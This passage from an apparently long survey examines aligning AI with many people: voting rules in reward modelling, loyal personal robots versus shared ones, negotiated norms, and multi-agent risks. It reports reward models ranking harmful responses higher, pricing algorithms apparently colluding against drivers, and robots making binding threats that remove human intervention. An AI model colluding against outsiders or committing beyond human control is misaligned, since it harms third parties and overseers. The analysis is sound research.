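| Distribution (ten score levels) | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on mixed labels scored the harmful response higher in about a quarter of the pairs, while a model trained on harmlessness labels alone almost never did. Predicting a distribution by itself raised this jailbreak rate. In the best case, adding the cautious score cut the number of failures from 47 pairs to 25 and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The method also detected the mixture without any information that the labels were mixed. In the mean-and-variance version, the response itself explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness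 labels, but only 0.53 for the two together.

This is an early result from one small 2023 model. The disagreement was between two labelling instructions, and the researchers used a language model to create part of it, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups of people with different values. They also scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

### The case for choosing the rule openly

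Conitzer and colleagues, including Russell, argue that since developers already combine people's preferences, they should use social choice theory to do it. They expect this to make systems fairer, to make answers to factual questions more accurate because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important, and to widen public acceptance. Their paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023.

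They propose several places where a voting rule could enter.

- **Before the reward model.** A jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a rule that the developers have chosen turns the rankings into one, and the reward model learns from that.
- **After the reward model.** A model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. Developers use it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of the public, and a social welfare function combines them into one reward.
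- **When the chatbot answers.** The language model writes many candidate responses, and simulated voters choose one or a small set. Three winning answers could, for example, become three bullet points.

The first proposal requires several people to judge each prompt, when one might have been enough. The other two need fewer labels but depend on predictions of how people would vote, which will probably be least accurate for groups that have provided little data. The position paper contains no experiment comparing these designs.

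### Duplicates, unanimity and majorities

One way to choose between voting rules is to list axioms, properties that any acceptable rule should have, and check which rules satisfy them. Under the Borda count, adding options that everyone ranks below an existing one can change the winner, which matters a great deal for language models. In the example with ten people, 90 staples won with 12 points to 8 for 90 paperclips. Suppose the robot also offers 89 or 88 paperclips, which nobody prefers to 90. The four people like Ann rank these two just behind 90 paperclips, and the six like Ben rank them last. With five options, 90 paperclips receive 4 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 28 points and 90 staples receive 6 × 4 = 24, so 90 paperclips now win.

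Language models often produce such near-duplicates, because many sampled responses are paraphrases of the same answer. A reward model may then favour an answer partly because of how many versions of it were sampled. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other candidate. Paraphrases of one answer then split the weight that a single version would have had. The repair works only as well as the measure of distance, so developers still have to decide when two answers count as the same.

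A second problem arises because real reward models cannot give every response a separate score. They have to score responses that no annotator has seen, so they calculate each score from the response's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. Ann's and Ben's utilities have this form, since they are weighted sums of the numbers of paperclips and staples. Ge and colleagues check two axioms.

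- **Pareto optimality.** If every annotator prefers A to B, A must score higher than B.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, it must be the result.

They prove that standard training can violate both. The result applies to the Bradley–Terry model and a large family of similar methods that penalise the reward model more the further it departs from annotators' choices. Changing any feature's weight alters the scores of many responses, so the best overall fit can misrank a pair on which everyone agrees if this improves the fit on enough other pairs. When each response has its own score, standard training never ignores a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues note that later work found the same failure in richer reward models than the linear one.

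Ge and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, any rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote also sometimes ignores a unanimous preference. Their rule therefore enforces unanimity separately. It builds a ranking from the top down, and at each place it puts the response with the most majority wins among those that the unanimous preferences and the linear model allow there. This rule satisfies both axioms. But it counts a 51–49 win the same as a 99–1 win, and in the example with ten people it would choose 90 staples, just as the Borda count does.

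These proofs show that failures can happen, but not how often. Ge and colleagues assume that every annotator ranks all the responses, whereas real datasets have a few comparisons from each person. It may be rare for a reward model to misrank a pair on which all annotators agree. A more practical difficulty is that the reward model may be unable to represent the ranking people want. A score proportional to the number of paperclips can rank 10, 20 and 30 paperclips in increasing or decreasing order, but it can never put 20 first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) observes that even polynomial scores may fall short and examines what is lost by imposing the axioms anyway. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies a related question in settings where the options have distances between them.

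### How much welfare a vote can lose

Distortion measures how much worse off people are under a bad rule, which axioms do not. It is the highest total welfare that any policy could achieve, divided by the total welfare that the rule delivers, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues present results by Gölz and colleagues for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model and whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. The parameter η measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in utility. For large η, the distortion of the Borda-like policy from standard training can reach at least about η but never exceeds a constant times η². When each annotator contributes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

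Sharper judgement makes things worse because annotators' mistakes carry information about how strong their preferences are. With η = 1, someone who values A above B by 0.5 chooses A 62% of the time, and someone who values A above B by 1 does so 73% of the time, so enough comparisons can distinguish the two. With η = 10, the figures are 99.3% and 99.995%, and a mild preference looks almost the same as a strong one.

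One rule does achieve the lower limit, and it chooses a lottery over responses instead of a single winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters that shows why one might want a lottery.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Response A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so whichever response wins, most voters prefer another one. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that no single response or other lottery beats it on average. Here it gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Against A, for instance, B loses by 1 vote and C wins by 7, and 7/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 7 = 0, so the lottery and A tie on average.

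Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. It trains a language model against versions of itself, without fitting a reward model, until no alternative policy would produce responses that people prefer more than half the time. In theory this achieves the best possible distortion. The resulting policy is a lottery over responses, so people who ask a divisive question receive different answers on different occasions. The lottery does not protect minorities, however. If one response beats every other by even a narrow majority, it receives all the probability, so the ten people who share the office-supplies robot would again get 90 staples every time.

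### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) borrows the max-min rule instead. It proposes a separate reward model for each group of people and one language model that serves them all. Its training maximises

min over groups u of F_u(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where F_u(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to the responses of policy π, and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training therefore concentrates on whichever group is currently worst served. With the ten people above, the robot would make 50 of each, which nobody values at less than 50. The sum, the vote and the max-min rule thus lead to three different decisions for the same people.

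*MPO* (2025) connects this method to weighted sums of the groups' scores, which give the same max-min policy when the weights are the least favourable possible. It reports that both approaches have practical limitations.

The max-min rule protects a small group with a lot to lose, but everyone else's combined losses can be very large. If one person like Ann shared the robot with 1,000 people like Ben, the robot would still make 50 of each. Compared with making 90 staples, she would gain 41 and the others would lose 4,000 in total. The result also depends on how the designers divide people into groups, since someone whose needs differ from the rest of their group gets no protection.

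The groups' scores have to be comparable too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of a reward model depends on how consistently people choose, so a group that answers more consistently will seem to have stronger preferences.

Ordinary comparisons may not reveal that there is a group to protect. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Annotators split evenly, as they would if nobody cared either way. Halpern and colleagues report that collecting two comparisons from each annotator instead of one can be enough to work out the mixture of preferences in the population, provided the preferences have a suitable structure. Asking people to pick the best of three responses, or recording how long they take to decide, can also help. The two-comparison result is among the most useful in this literature because asking each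 person a second question is a much smaller change than adopting a new training method.

### Public input in practice

Some developers and researchers have sought opinions from beyond the usual pool of hired annotators. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses according to a written list of principles, which the company's researchers originally chose. Collective Constitutional AI, a later project, drew on public input for the list. PRISM is a dataset of feedback from participants around the world, which researchers use to study how judgements of chatbots vary between people and cultures. The Habermas machine is an AI mediator that helps a group find a shared position.

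These projects gather opinions at different stages, and success at one stage does not validate a voting rule at another. For example, a good public process for writing principles does not settle how a reward model should treat annotators who apply the principles differently. Halpern and colleagues mention all three projects only in passing, and they argue against the Borda count and for its rivals using only theorems.

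### Which options, whose votes, which rule

An election has a list of candidates, but a chatbot could give any of an enormous number of answers, which Conitzer and colleagues accept is a difficulty. The options in the vote could be all possible settings of the model's parameters, which nobody could compare, or all possible responses, or a handful of samples. In practice developers use samples, and the reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who never gave feedback. Every guarantee about the vote can fail at this point, as Ge and colleagues' result on unanimity shows. Voting on the samples when the chatbot answers would avoid some of this generalisation, but the voters would be simulations.

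Who should vote is just as uncertain. Developers have mostly recruited annotators through crowd-work platforms and contractors, and these workers are not a representative sample of the people a chatbot affects. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative group the way governments select citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their votes. They add that small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. No counting rule can make up for missing voters, so even a max-min rule would fail the poorer students in the Pell Grant example if none of them had given feedback.

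People will also disagree about the rule. For the 23 voters above, the Borda count ranks the responses C, B, A. Instant run-off, which repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first-place votes, gives A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority in the circle, gives B, C, A. Each response wins under one respectable rule, so a company that can choose the rule after seeing the votes can choose the outcome. It therefore matters that developers announce the rule in advance. Whichever rule they announce, some annotators may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

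Defenders of social choice can reply that RLHF without an explicit voting rule still uses an implicit one, usually close to the Borda count, and that a visible rule is easier to criticise. This is a good argument for openness, but it may not give people a reason to accept the outcome, since those who would lose under a rule can also object to the rule.

Another objection is that annotators' choices may be the wrong thing to count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticizes current methods for confusing judgements about whether a response meets a particular standard with overall preferences. In the jailbreak experiment's dataset, for example, annotators who chose the less harmful response were following an instruction, and may well not have preferred that response themselves. Standard training then weighed helpfulness against harmlessness as if they were two blocs of voters, so a response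 could make up for being dangerous by being useful. A better voting rule would change how the two are weighed, but most people would probably say that some kinds of harm should not be put to a vote.

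## The views that reject a single shared objective: a robot for each person, or agreed norms

Weighted sums, bargaining over policies and voting rules all give one robot a single objective to pursue for everyone. Some researchers doubt that such an objective is workable or even desirable. One alternative is to give each person a loyal robot and leave conflicts to bargaining, markets and the law. Another is to require every robot, whoever owns it, to follow norms that the people it affects could accept.

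### The case for a loyal robot

A designer of personal robots can skip the most disputed steps of the other approaches, which are choosing weights for Ann and Ben and putting their utilities on a common scale. Ann's robot has to learn only what Ann wants, so the methods for one-human assistance games apply to it directly. When the two shared a robot that maximised the sum of their utilities, tripling Ben's utilities changed what it made, although his preferences stayed the same. Ben's own robot would make the same thing either way. Ann also knows that her robot acts for her, as a lawyer would.

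People with separate robots can still benefit from each other. Suppose Ann's robot makes 90 staples and Ben's makes 90 paperclips, and neither robot can make the other item. Ann, who cares mostly about paperclips (θ = 0.9), gets a utility of 9 from her staples, and Ben (θ = 0.4) gets 36 from his paperclips. If they swap everything, Ann has 81 and Ben has 54. Both gain, without anyone comparing Ann's utility with Ben's. Other exchange rates would also leave both better off, so the split of the gains depends on how well each robot bargains.

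In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies, drawing on Austrian economists' case against central planning. A single AI system that served everyone would have to infer everyone's preferences and coordinate global production to satisfy them, whereas decentralised markets can sometimes reach decisions with exponentially less computation. They also doubt that anyone would build an impartially benevolent system, because developers need investors' money and answer to their own governments. If someone did build it, whoever controlled it would hold immense power. They argue that where AI systems barely affect outsiders, people who cannot agree lose little by each running their own.

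### Loyalty at other people's expense

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that giving each person their own robot favours people who care least about others. In an example from the book, as reported by Rohin Shah, Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, so her robot arranges for Ivan to be even later. A more considerate owner's robot would reject this plan because the owner would dislike it, so selfish owners have more plans available to them.

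Russell doubts that laws against antisocial behaviour by robots would solve the problem, because he expects very capable systems to find loopholes and do things that are legal but still antisocial, such as jumping queues. He sees the same difficulty in writing a complete objective for a machine, because people cannot list in advance everything they would object to.

Shah finds this convincing if one person suddenly acquires a superintelligent assistant, but less so if everybody has one. People already penalise each other socially for breaking norms, and their robots might help them impose those penalties. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI makes it easier to violate norms or easier to detect and punish violations.

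### Two loyal robots and one small town

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a low-stakes example of how AI could help people pursue selfish interests. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its owner could choose later and cancel the rest.

Suppose that Ann and Ben live in a small town and each has such an assistant. If each robot books one table, the evening is worth 6 to each owner. If Ann's robot books every table and Ben's does not, she can choose where to eat that evening, which is worth 8 to her, while Ben eats at home, which is worth 1 to him. If both robots try to book every table, each gets some of them, the restaurants start charging for cancellations, and the evening is worth 3 to each owner.

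| | Ben's robot books one table | Ben's robot books everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's robot books one table** | Ann 6, Ben 6 | Ann 1, Ben 8 |
| **Ann's robot books everything** | Ann 8, Ben 1 | Ann 3, Ben 3 |

Whatever Ben's robot does, Ann's robot serves her better by booking everything. She gets 8 instead of 6 if Ben's robot books one table, and 3 instead of 1 if it books everything. Ben's robot is in the same position, so both owners end up with 3 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though each robot knows exactly what its owner wants and makes the best available choice. A single robot choosing for both would book one table for each, whether it maximised the sum, the product or the lower of the two utilities.

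Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal when people's interests partly overlap, so the term covers two robots that waste tables as well as two armies fighting. They conclude that aligning each system with its principal is not enough, because capable, aligned systems may still produce disastrous results together, even when their objectives are very similar.

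The game also shows how Russell's objection works. Suppose Ann counts Ben's evening at half the value of her own, while Ben does not count hers at all. If Ben's robot books everything, booking one table is worth 1 + 4 = 5 to Ann, and booking everything is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. If Ben's robot books one table, booking one table is worth 9 to her and booking everything is worth 8.5. Her robot therefore books one table whatever Ben's robot does. Ben's robot books the rest, so he has an evening worth 8 and she has the sandwich, worth 1. The result is the same for any weight above 0.4 that Ann gives to Ben's evening. Both robots are perfectly loyal to their owners, and Ann is worse off because she is more considerate than Ben.

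### What a second robot adds

In a multi-principal assistance game, one robot learns from several people and then plans alone. When there are two robots, each robot's best action depends on what the other will do, and the other is making the same calculation. Each robot also knows things about its owner that the other doesn't, and it may have reason to hide them.

Suppose Ben's robot is selling a bicycle that he values at $40. It knows that the bicycle is worth either $100 or $60 to Ann, with equal probability. If it asks for $100, it makes $60 half the time, or $30 on average. If it asks for $60, it makes $20 for certain. So it asks for $100, and half the time there is no sale, even though the bicycle is worth $20 more to Ann than to Ben. Ann's robot cannot help by saying that she would pay only $60, because it would have reason to say so even if the bicycle were worth $100 to her. Hammond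 and colleagues point out that failures like this come from incentives, so more capable robots will not necessarily avoid them.

Repeated dealings can give each robot a reason to leave tables for the other. Suppose that after each evening the two robots have a probability q of competing for tables again. Each books one table until the other books everything, and from then on books everything itself. A robot that keeps to this arrangement earns its owner 6 each evening, and a robot that breaks it earns 8 once and 3 on every later evening. The owner does at least as well when the robot keeps to it if 6/(1 − q) ≥ 8 + 3q/(1 − q), which holds when q is at least 0.4.

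But each robot has to recognise the other. An owner with a bad reputation could delete a robot and start a new one. Hammond and colleagues therefore suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers, so that other agents and people can track their behaviour.

The same kind of learning can work against outsiders. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues describe research by Assad and colleagues, who found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in all markets with more than one. This was probably because the algorithms learned not to undercut each other, which benefited their owners at the expense of drivers. A designer who wants robots to cooperate over restaurant tables therefore has to consider who else their cooperation affects.

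Robots may also be able to bind themselves more firmly than people can. If Ann's and Ben's robots could read each other's code, each could commit to booking one table on condition that the other did the same, and both owners would get 6. But Ann's robot could use the same ability to make a threat. Suppose Ann and Ben can pay each other in the same units as their payoffs, and her robot commits to booking everything unless Ben's robot books one table and Ben pays her 2. Ben gets 4 if he gives in and at most 3 if he refuses, so he pays, and Ann gets 8. If both robots make this threat at once, neither can back down and both owners get 3. Hammond and colleagues warn of such "commitment races", and add that a commitment is often credible only if no human can intervene, which gives owners a reason to give up control of the decision.

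Suppose both robots run on the same underlying model, and Ann's robot thinks Ben's robot will make the same choice with probability p. It then expects 1 + 5p from booking one table and 8 − 5p from booking everything, so one table looks better if p is above 0.7. Some decision theorists accept this reasoning. Others reply that Ann's robot cannot influence what Ben's robot does, so booking everything is still better.

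The robots may also differ in strength. If Ben's robot is faster, it will get the best tables when both try to book everything, and the bottom-right cell might become Ann 2, Ben 7. Each robot still does best by booking everything, but Ben no longer has reason to regret the outcome. Ann would have to pay him more than 1 for him to agree to stop.

### Experiments with several agents

Robots can fail to coordinate even when they share an objective. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, in which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, in which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training. The researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often such conflicts would arise by accident.

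GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024) is a test closer to the restaurant game. Groups of language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and each agent gained by taking more than its share. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, and the agents were not working for real people.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and real goods. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. Each volunteer received a budget of $100 and an agent with instructions based on the interview. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals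 were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners met to hand over the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Ratings of the deals clustered around 4, which meant fair to both sides.

The researchers also ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. The participants did not know that the models differed, so the researchers could measure how much a stronger agent helped its user.

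In the mixed markets, people whose agents ran on Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus.

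People with the weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people were choosing at random, a split at least this favourable to Opus would occur about one time in six, so the survey is too small to rule out a modest preference. One defence of loyal robots is that competition will protect people, because anyone with a poor robot can switch to a better one. The survey weakens this defence, because people will not switch if they cannot tell that they are losing.

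The experiment also offers slight evidence against Russell's worry. Some owners told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked theirs to be nice. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices, and the instruction had no statistically significant effect after the researchers controlled for those. It did not help buyers either. In this market, having a better model made more difference than telling the agent to bargain hard. But the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, and haggling over items such as a plush dog gives an agent little opportunity to harm strangers.

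### Whether sharing would prevent a race

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch feared a race between countries, which is a reason to prefer a shared robot. The race has the same structure as the restaurant game, except that countries skip safety tests instead of booking every table. A jointly owned system would remove the reason to hurry.

Critch concludes that asking whose values a shared system ought to serve is pointless if the parties would rather have their own systems, because the shared one will then never be built. On this view, a shared robot with debatable weights may be better than two robots that each serve their owners perfectly.

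Simulations by Rivera and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues describe, give some support to the worry about escalation. Language-model agents controlled eight imaginary countries, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. All five models tested escalated in some form, although peaceful options were available. But the countries already had separate systems, so the simulations did not test Critch's claim that the prospect of sharing would stop countries from racing to build such systems.

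Sharing a robot does not remove the temptation to defect. If Ann and Ben own a robot that books one table for each of them, Ben can still gain 2 by secretly buying another robot that books the rest. Sharing also does not remove differences in strength. If Ben's fast robot would get him 7 on his own, he will join only if the shared robot gives him more than 7 of the 12 units available, which leaves Ann with less than 5. A system shared by two countries may also be bad for everyone else, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' warning about concentrated power would apply to it.

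Sharing one robot and giving each person their own differ less if robots can make binding agreements. Critch and Russell count a corporation as an agent with several principals, and they apply their theorem to contracts and treaties. Two robots that are each loyal to their own person but commit to a complete contract are, in effect, following one shared policy, so the disagreement is then about whether such contracts will hold.

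### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour many AI systems over one, but they do not want any system to be unconditionally loyal. They argue that even a single person's preferences are not the right target. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and these preferences change over time and between contexts. Some choices are also hard because neither option is better, and this is lost when a utility function scores every option on one scale. A system should therefore treat preferences as evidence of what someone values.

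They propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role. A general-purpose assistant should therefore do what a good assistant would do. A good assistant recognises that it may be wrong about what someone wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them and leaves the decision to her. It gives her deeper values priority over a passing request, and it does not manipulate those values. It also respects other people, so it may try to talk her out of an angry plan and refuse to harm someone directly. Such an assistant would help Harriet get to her meeting faster but would not delay Ivan.

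Other roles have other standards, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people a system affects should negotiate these standards, an approach they call contractualist in a broad sense. They expect three practical benefits:

- Nobody has to be unusually benevolent. Self-interested people can accept a norm because they gain from it, and good institutions can make it costly to withdraw.
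- A robot that follows norms has to learn a limited set of constraints, which takes less information and computation than estimating everyone's preferences.
- People can debate broad requirements without having to settle every detail of how developers train a system.

In the restaurant game, the norm could limit each assistant to holding one table per meal. Ann and Ben would each get 6 instead of 3, so both would accept it. No one would have to weigh Ann's evening against Ben's, and each robot could still do its best for its owner within the rule.

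If Ben's robot is faster and he already gets 7, whether this norm is fair depends on the theory of agreement. In one tradition, which includes the philosopher David Gauthier, a norm is fair if everyone benefits from it relative to a fair starting position. Ben can reject the norm or demand a payment if his fast robot counts as part of his starting position, but not if both people should bargain as equals. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle, and losing an advantage in grabbing tables does not look like a reasonable ground for rejection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards this kind of theory, and say that developers should be able to justify a system's standards to each person it affects. They want the standards to be legitimate as well as fair where systems exercise power over people.

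### How to find the norms

The simplest method is to ask people for principles, as the Collective Constitutional AI project did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention moral graph elicitation, which reconciles people's values through moral reflection. They also describe methods that use a language model and repeated rounds of criticism to find statements that people with different opinions can accept. They concede that these techniques apply mainly to chat assistants and lack a general theory.

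A robot might also learn existing norms by observation, as newcomers to a country pick up its customs. People do this quickly and can usually work out how a rule applies to a case that nobody foresaw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to have the same ability. This would partly answer Russell's objection about loopholes, because a robot that understood why queues exist would not jump one just because the rules failed to forbid it. But the robot would also need to have compliance as a goal, since a robot that worked only for its owner could use the same understanding to find loopholes.

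When negotiation would be too slow or costly, a system could follow the norms that people would have agreed to if they had bargained. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this idea from research on "virtual bargaining" and think it would usually be necessary, since real agreements are always incomplete. But the system then relies on its own model of what people would accept, and someone may object that she never agreed to the norm. The method therefore needs a way for people to correct the system's estimate.

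Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also call for new institutions, including democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems. They argue that without such institutions there would be no collective "we" to endorse a norm.

### Whether aggregation comes back

Critics can reply that choosing a norm still requires combining people's preferences. Ann and Ben might consider three versions of the one-table rule. If Ann always chooses first, they get 7 and 5. If Ben always chooses first, they get 5 and 7. If they take turns, they get 6 each on average. Both prefer every version to the 3 they would each get without a rule, so mutual benefit does not determine which version to choose. They need another principle, such as a sum, a max-min rule, equal treatment or a vote. With three or more candidate norms and many people, Arrow's theorem applies to a vote on norms just as it does to a vote on chatbot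 responses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own examples involve aggregation. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto even if most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. This would give a few people's objections more weight than the majority's enjoyment. If most annotators fail to recognise a demeaning stereotype as harmful, developers might recruit the people it demeans, who are likely to know more about its effects. In cases of serious disagreement, developers might even give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. They would then have to compare the strength of different people's feelings, which the contractualist approach was meant to avoid.

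Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim to have eliminated aggregation. They distinguish the procedure a developer uses from the standard that makes its result right. They argue that a vote or a veto can be a good way to find out what people could accept, even if the count is not what the system should optimise. They also expect people to agree much more easily on a few principles than on a scale that compares everyone's utilities across all possible outcomes.

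This is a reasonable defence, because the disagreement that remains is smaller. Ann and Ben get 6 units each if they take turns and 3 each without a rule, so each has 3 units at stake in whether to have a rule, but only 2 in which version to adopt. People can also settle such questions one role at a time, so an unfair rule for restaurant bookings need not spread to medical advice. But someone still has to decide who counts as affected and which objections are reasonable, and these decisions can matter as much as a choice of weights.

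Requiring unanimity also lets people who benefit from the lack of a rule keep things as they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that agreement may fail, and that failure is dangerous when one party's system does great harm to others. They hope that the parties in such cases will at least negotiate minimal safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes. Critch's two racing countries are such a case, and a shared system would offer them more than this hope if they could be persuaded to adopt one.

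### Making norms hold

A norm against booking every table does not change the incentive to do so. Ben's robot still gains 2 by breaking the rule while Ann's keeps it, unless someone detects the breach and penalises it. Hammond and colleagues, writing the year after *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* appeared, therefore give more attention to enforcement. Besides identifiers and reputations, they discuss liability rules for harm caused by AI agents, and ways to monitor agents without exposing their owners' private business. They prefer community-enforced norms to robots that can make unbreakable commitments, because such commitments also make threats more credible. A robot could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards.

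Little of this machinery is in place. In its account of Project Deal, published in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Anthropic itself set the rules under which the agents traded in that experimental market.

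## Which one-human results survive when a second human is added

Building a robot for several people would be much easier if designers could solve the one-human problem for each person and then combine the answers. The first MPAG paper, by Fickinger and colleagues, proves a theorem that supports this plan. If IRL gives the robot a probability for each reward function a person might have, the robot achieves the highest expected welfare by averaging the welfare function W over those probabilities and planning to maximise that average.

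The theorem takes the probabilities as given and assumes that the robot acts alone. One-human theory also has results about planning with people, averaging uncertain estimates, deferring to an off switch, and learning from choices. The tests of the first three below are new calculations from the published definitions, not results from the papers. The MPAG papers tested the fourth.

### Planning as a single agent

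An imaginary coordinator turns the one-human game into a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The same construction works for N humans if each knows only her own θ, everyone sees every state and action, and everyone follows the coordinator. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and each person a rule for choosing her action based on her θ. The reward is the sum of everyone's rewards. Each hidden state combines the state of the world with every person's θ, so there are |S| × |Θ|ᴺ hidden states. As in the one-human game, nobody has a private history to remember.

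The number of hidden states grows exponentially with the number of people. With ten possible values of θ, each state of the world corresponds to 10 hidden states for one person, 100 for two and 100,000 for five. The building game in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values of θ, so two people with separate house plans would have about 10⁸⁰⁰ combinations. These numbers overstate the difficulty if the prior treats people's preferences as independent. Each person's rule depends only on their own θ, so the robot's beliefs about Ann and Ben stay independent, and it can store one belief per person.

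The coordinator also has more combinations of rules and actions to choose from. In the kitchen example, adding a second cook raises the number from 64 to 1,024 with two recipes, and from about four million to over four trillion with ten. Malik and colleagues' shortcut does not carry over directly, because it relies on the human knowing the full state, and Ann does not know which recipe Ben wants.

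A more serious problem is that people may not want to follow the plan. With one human, an optimal pair of policies is always an equilibrium, because if either player could raise the shared reward by departing from it, the pair would not be optimal. With two humans, one of them may gain from a departure that lowers the total reward.

In the office-supplies game, for example, Ann and Ben each make two items for themselves, and then the robot acts. Each person's θ is 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. The best team plan is for each person to make two staples if their θ is 0.1, one staple and one paperclip if it is 0.4, and two paperclips if it is 0.9, so the robot learns both values exactly. To maximise the sum, the robot then makes 90 paperclips if the average θ is above 5/9, 90 staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

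Suppose Ann's θ is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.4. The average is 0.65, so the robot makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 81 to Ann and 36 to Ben. If Ben makes two staples instead of one paperclip and one staple, the robot takes his θ to be 0.1. The average falls to 0.5, and the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to Ben. If Ann's θ is 0.1 or 0.4, the robot makes 90 staples whichever Ben chooses. He also prefers two staples to one of each for his own use. Breaking the plan is therefore always better for him, although when Ann's θ is 0.9 it lowers the total value of the robot's output to Ann and Ben from 117 to 100.

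Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that an optimal plan could at least help train a person to teach her robot better. With two people, each would also need a reason to follow the plan.

### Acting on the average estimate

When a robot acts alone after a learning phase and the reward is linear in θ, it needs only the average of its belief about θ to act optimally. This still holds with two humans if the robot maximises the sum of Ann's and Ben's rewards, even with fixed unequal weights. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the robot can replace each person's θ with its average, whether or not their preferences are correlated.

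The result fails for a robot that maximizes the worse-off person's reward. Suppose that Ann's and Ben's θs are each equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. Each θ averages 0.6, so a robot that uses only the averages expects 90 paperclips to give each person a reward of 54. Making 50 of each would give each person 50, so the robot makes paperclips. But the worse-off person's reward from 90 paperclips is 90 times the lower θ, and its expected value depends on how the two θs are related.

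| How the two θs are related | Expected reward of the worse-off person from 90 paperclips | Best choice for max-min |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 54 | 90 paperclips |
| Independent | 36 | 50 of each |
| Always different | 18 | 50 of each |

Each person's average is 0.6 in every row, so the robot cannot decide what to do from the averages alone. It needs the joint probabilities of everyone's preferences. This is also why Fickinger and colleagues' theorem uses the average of W, not W applied to the averages.

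A designer could make the rule hold again by changing the objective to maximising the lower of the two expected rewards, which depends only on the averages. But this objective would count a coin toss that gives everything to Ann or everything to Ben as fair to both, even though one of them is certain to end up with nothing. Some people will accept that, as in Diamond's kidney example, and others will want the robot to take the actual outcome into account.

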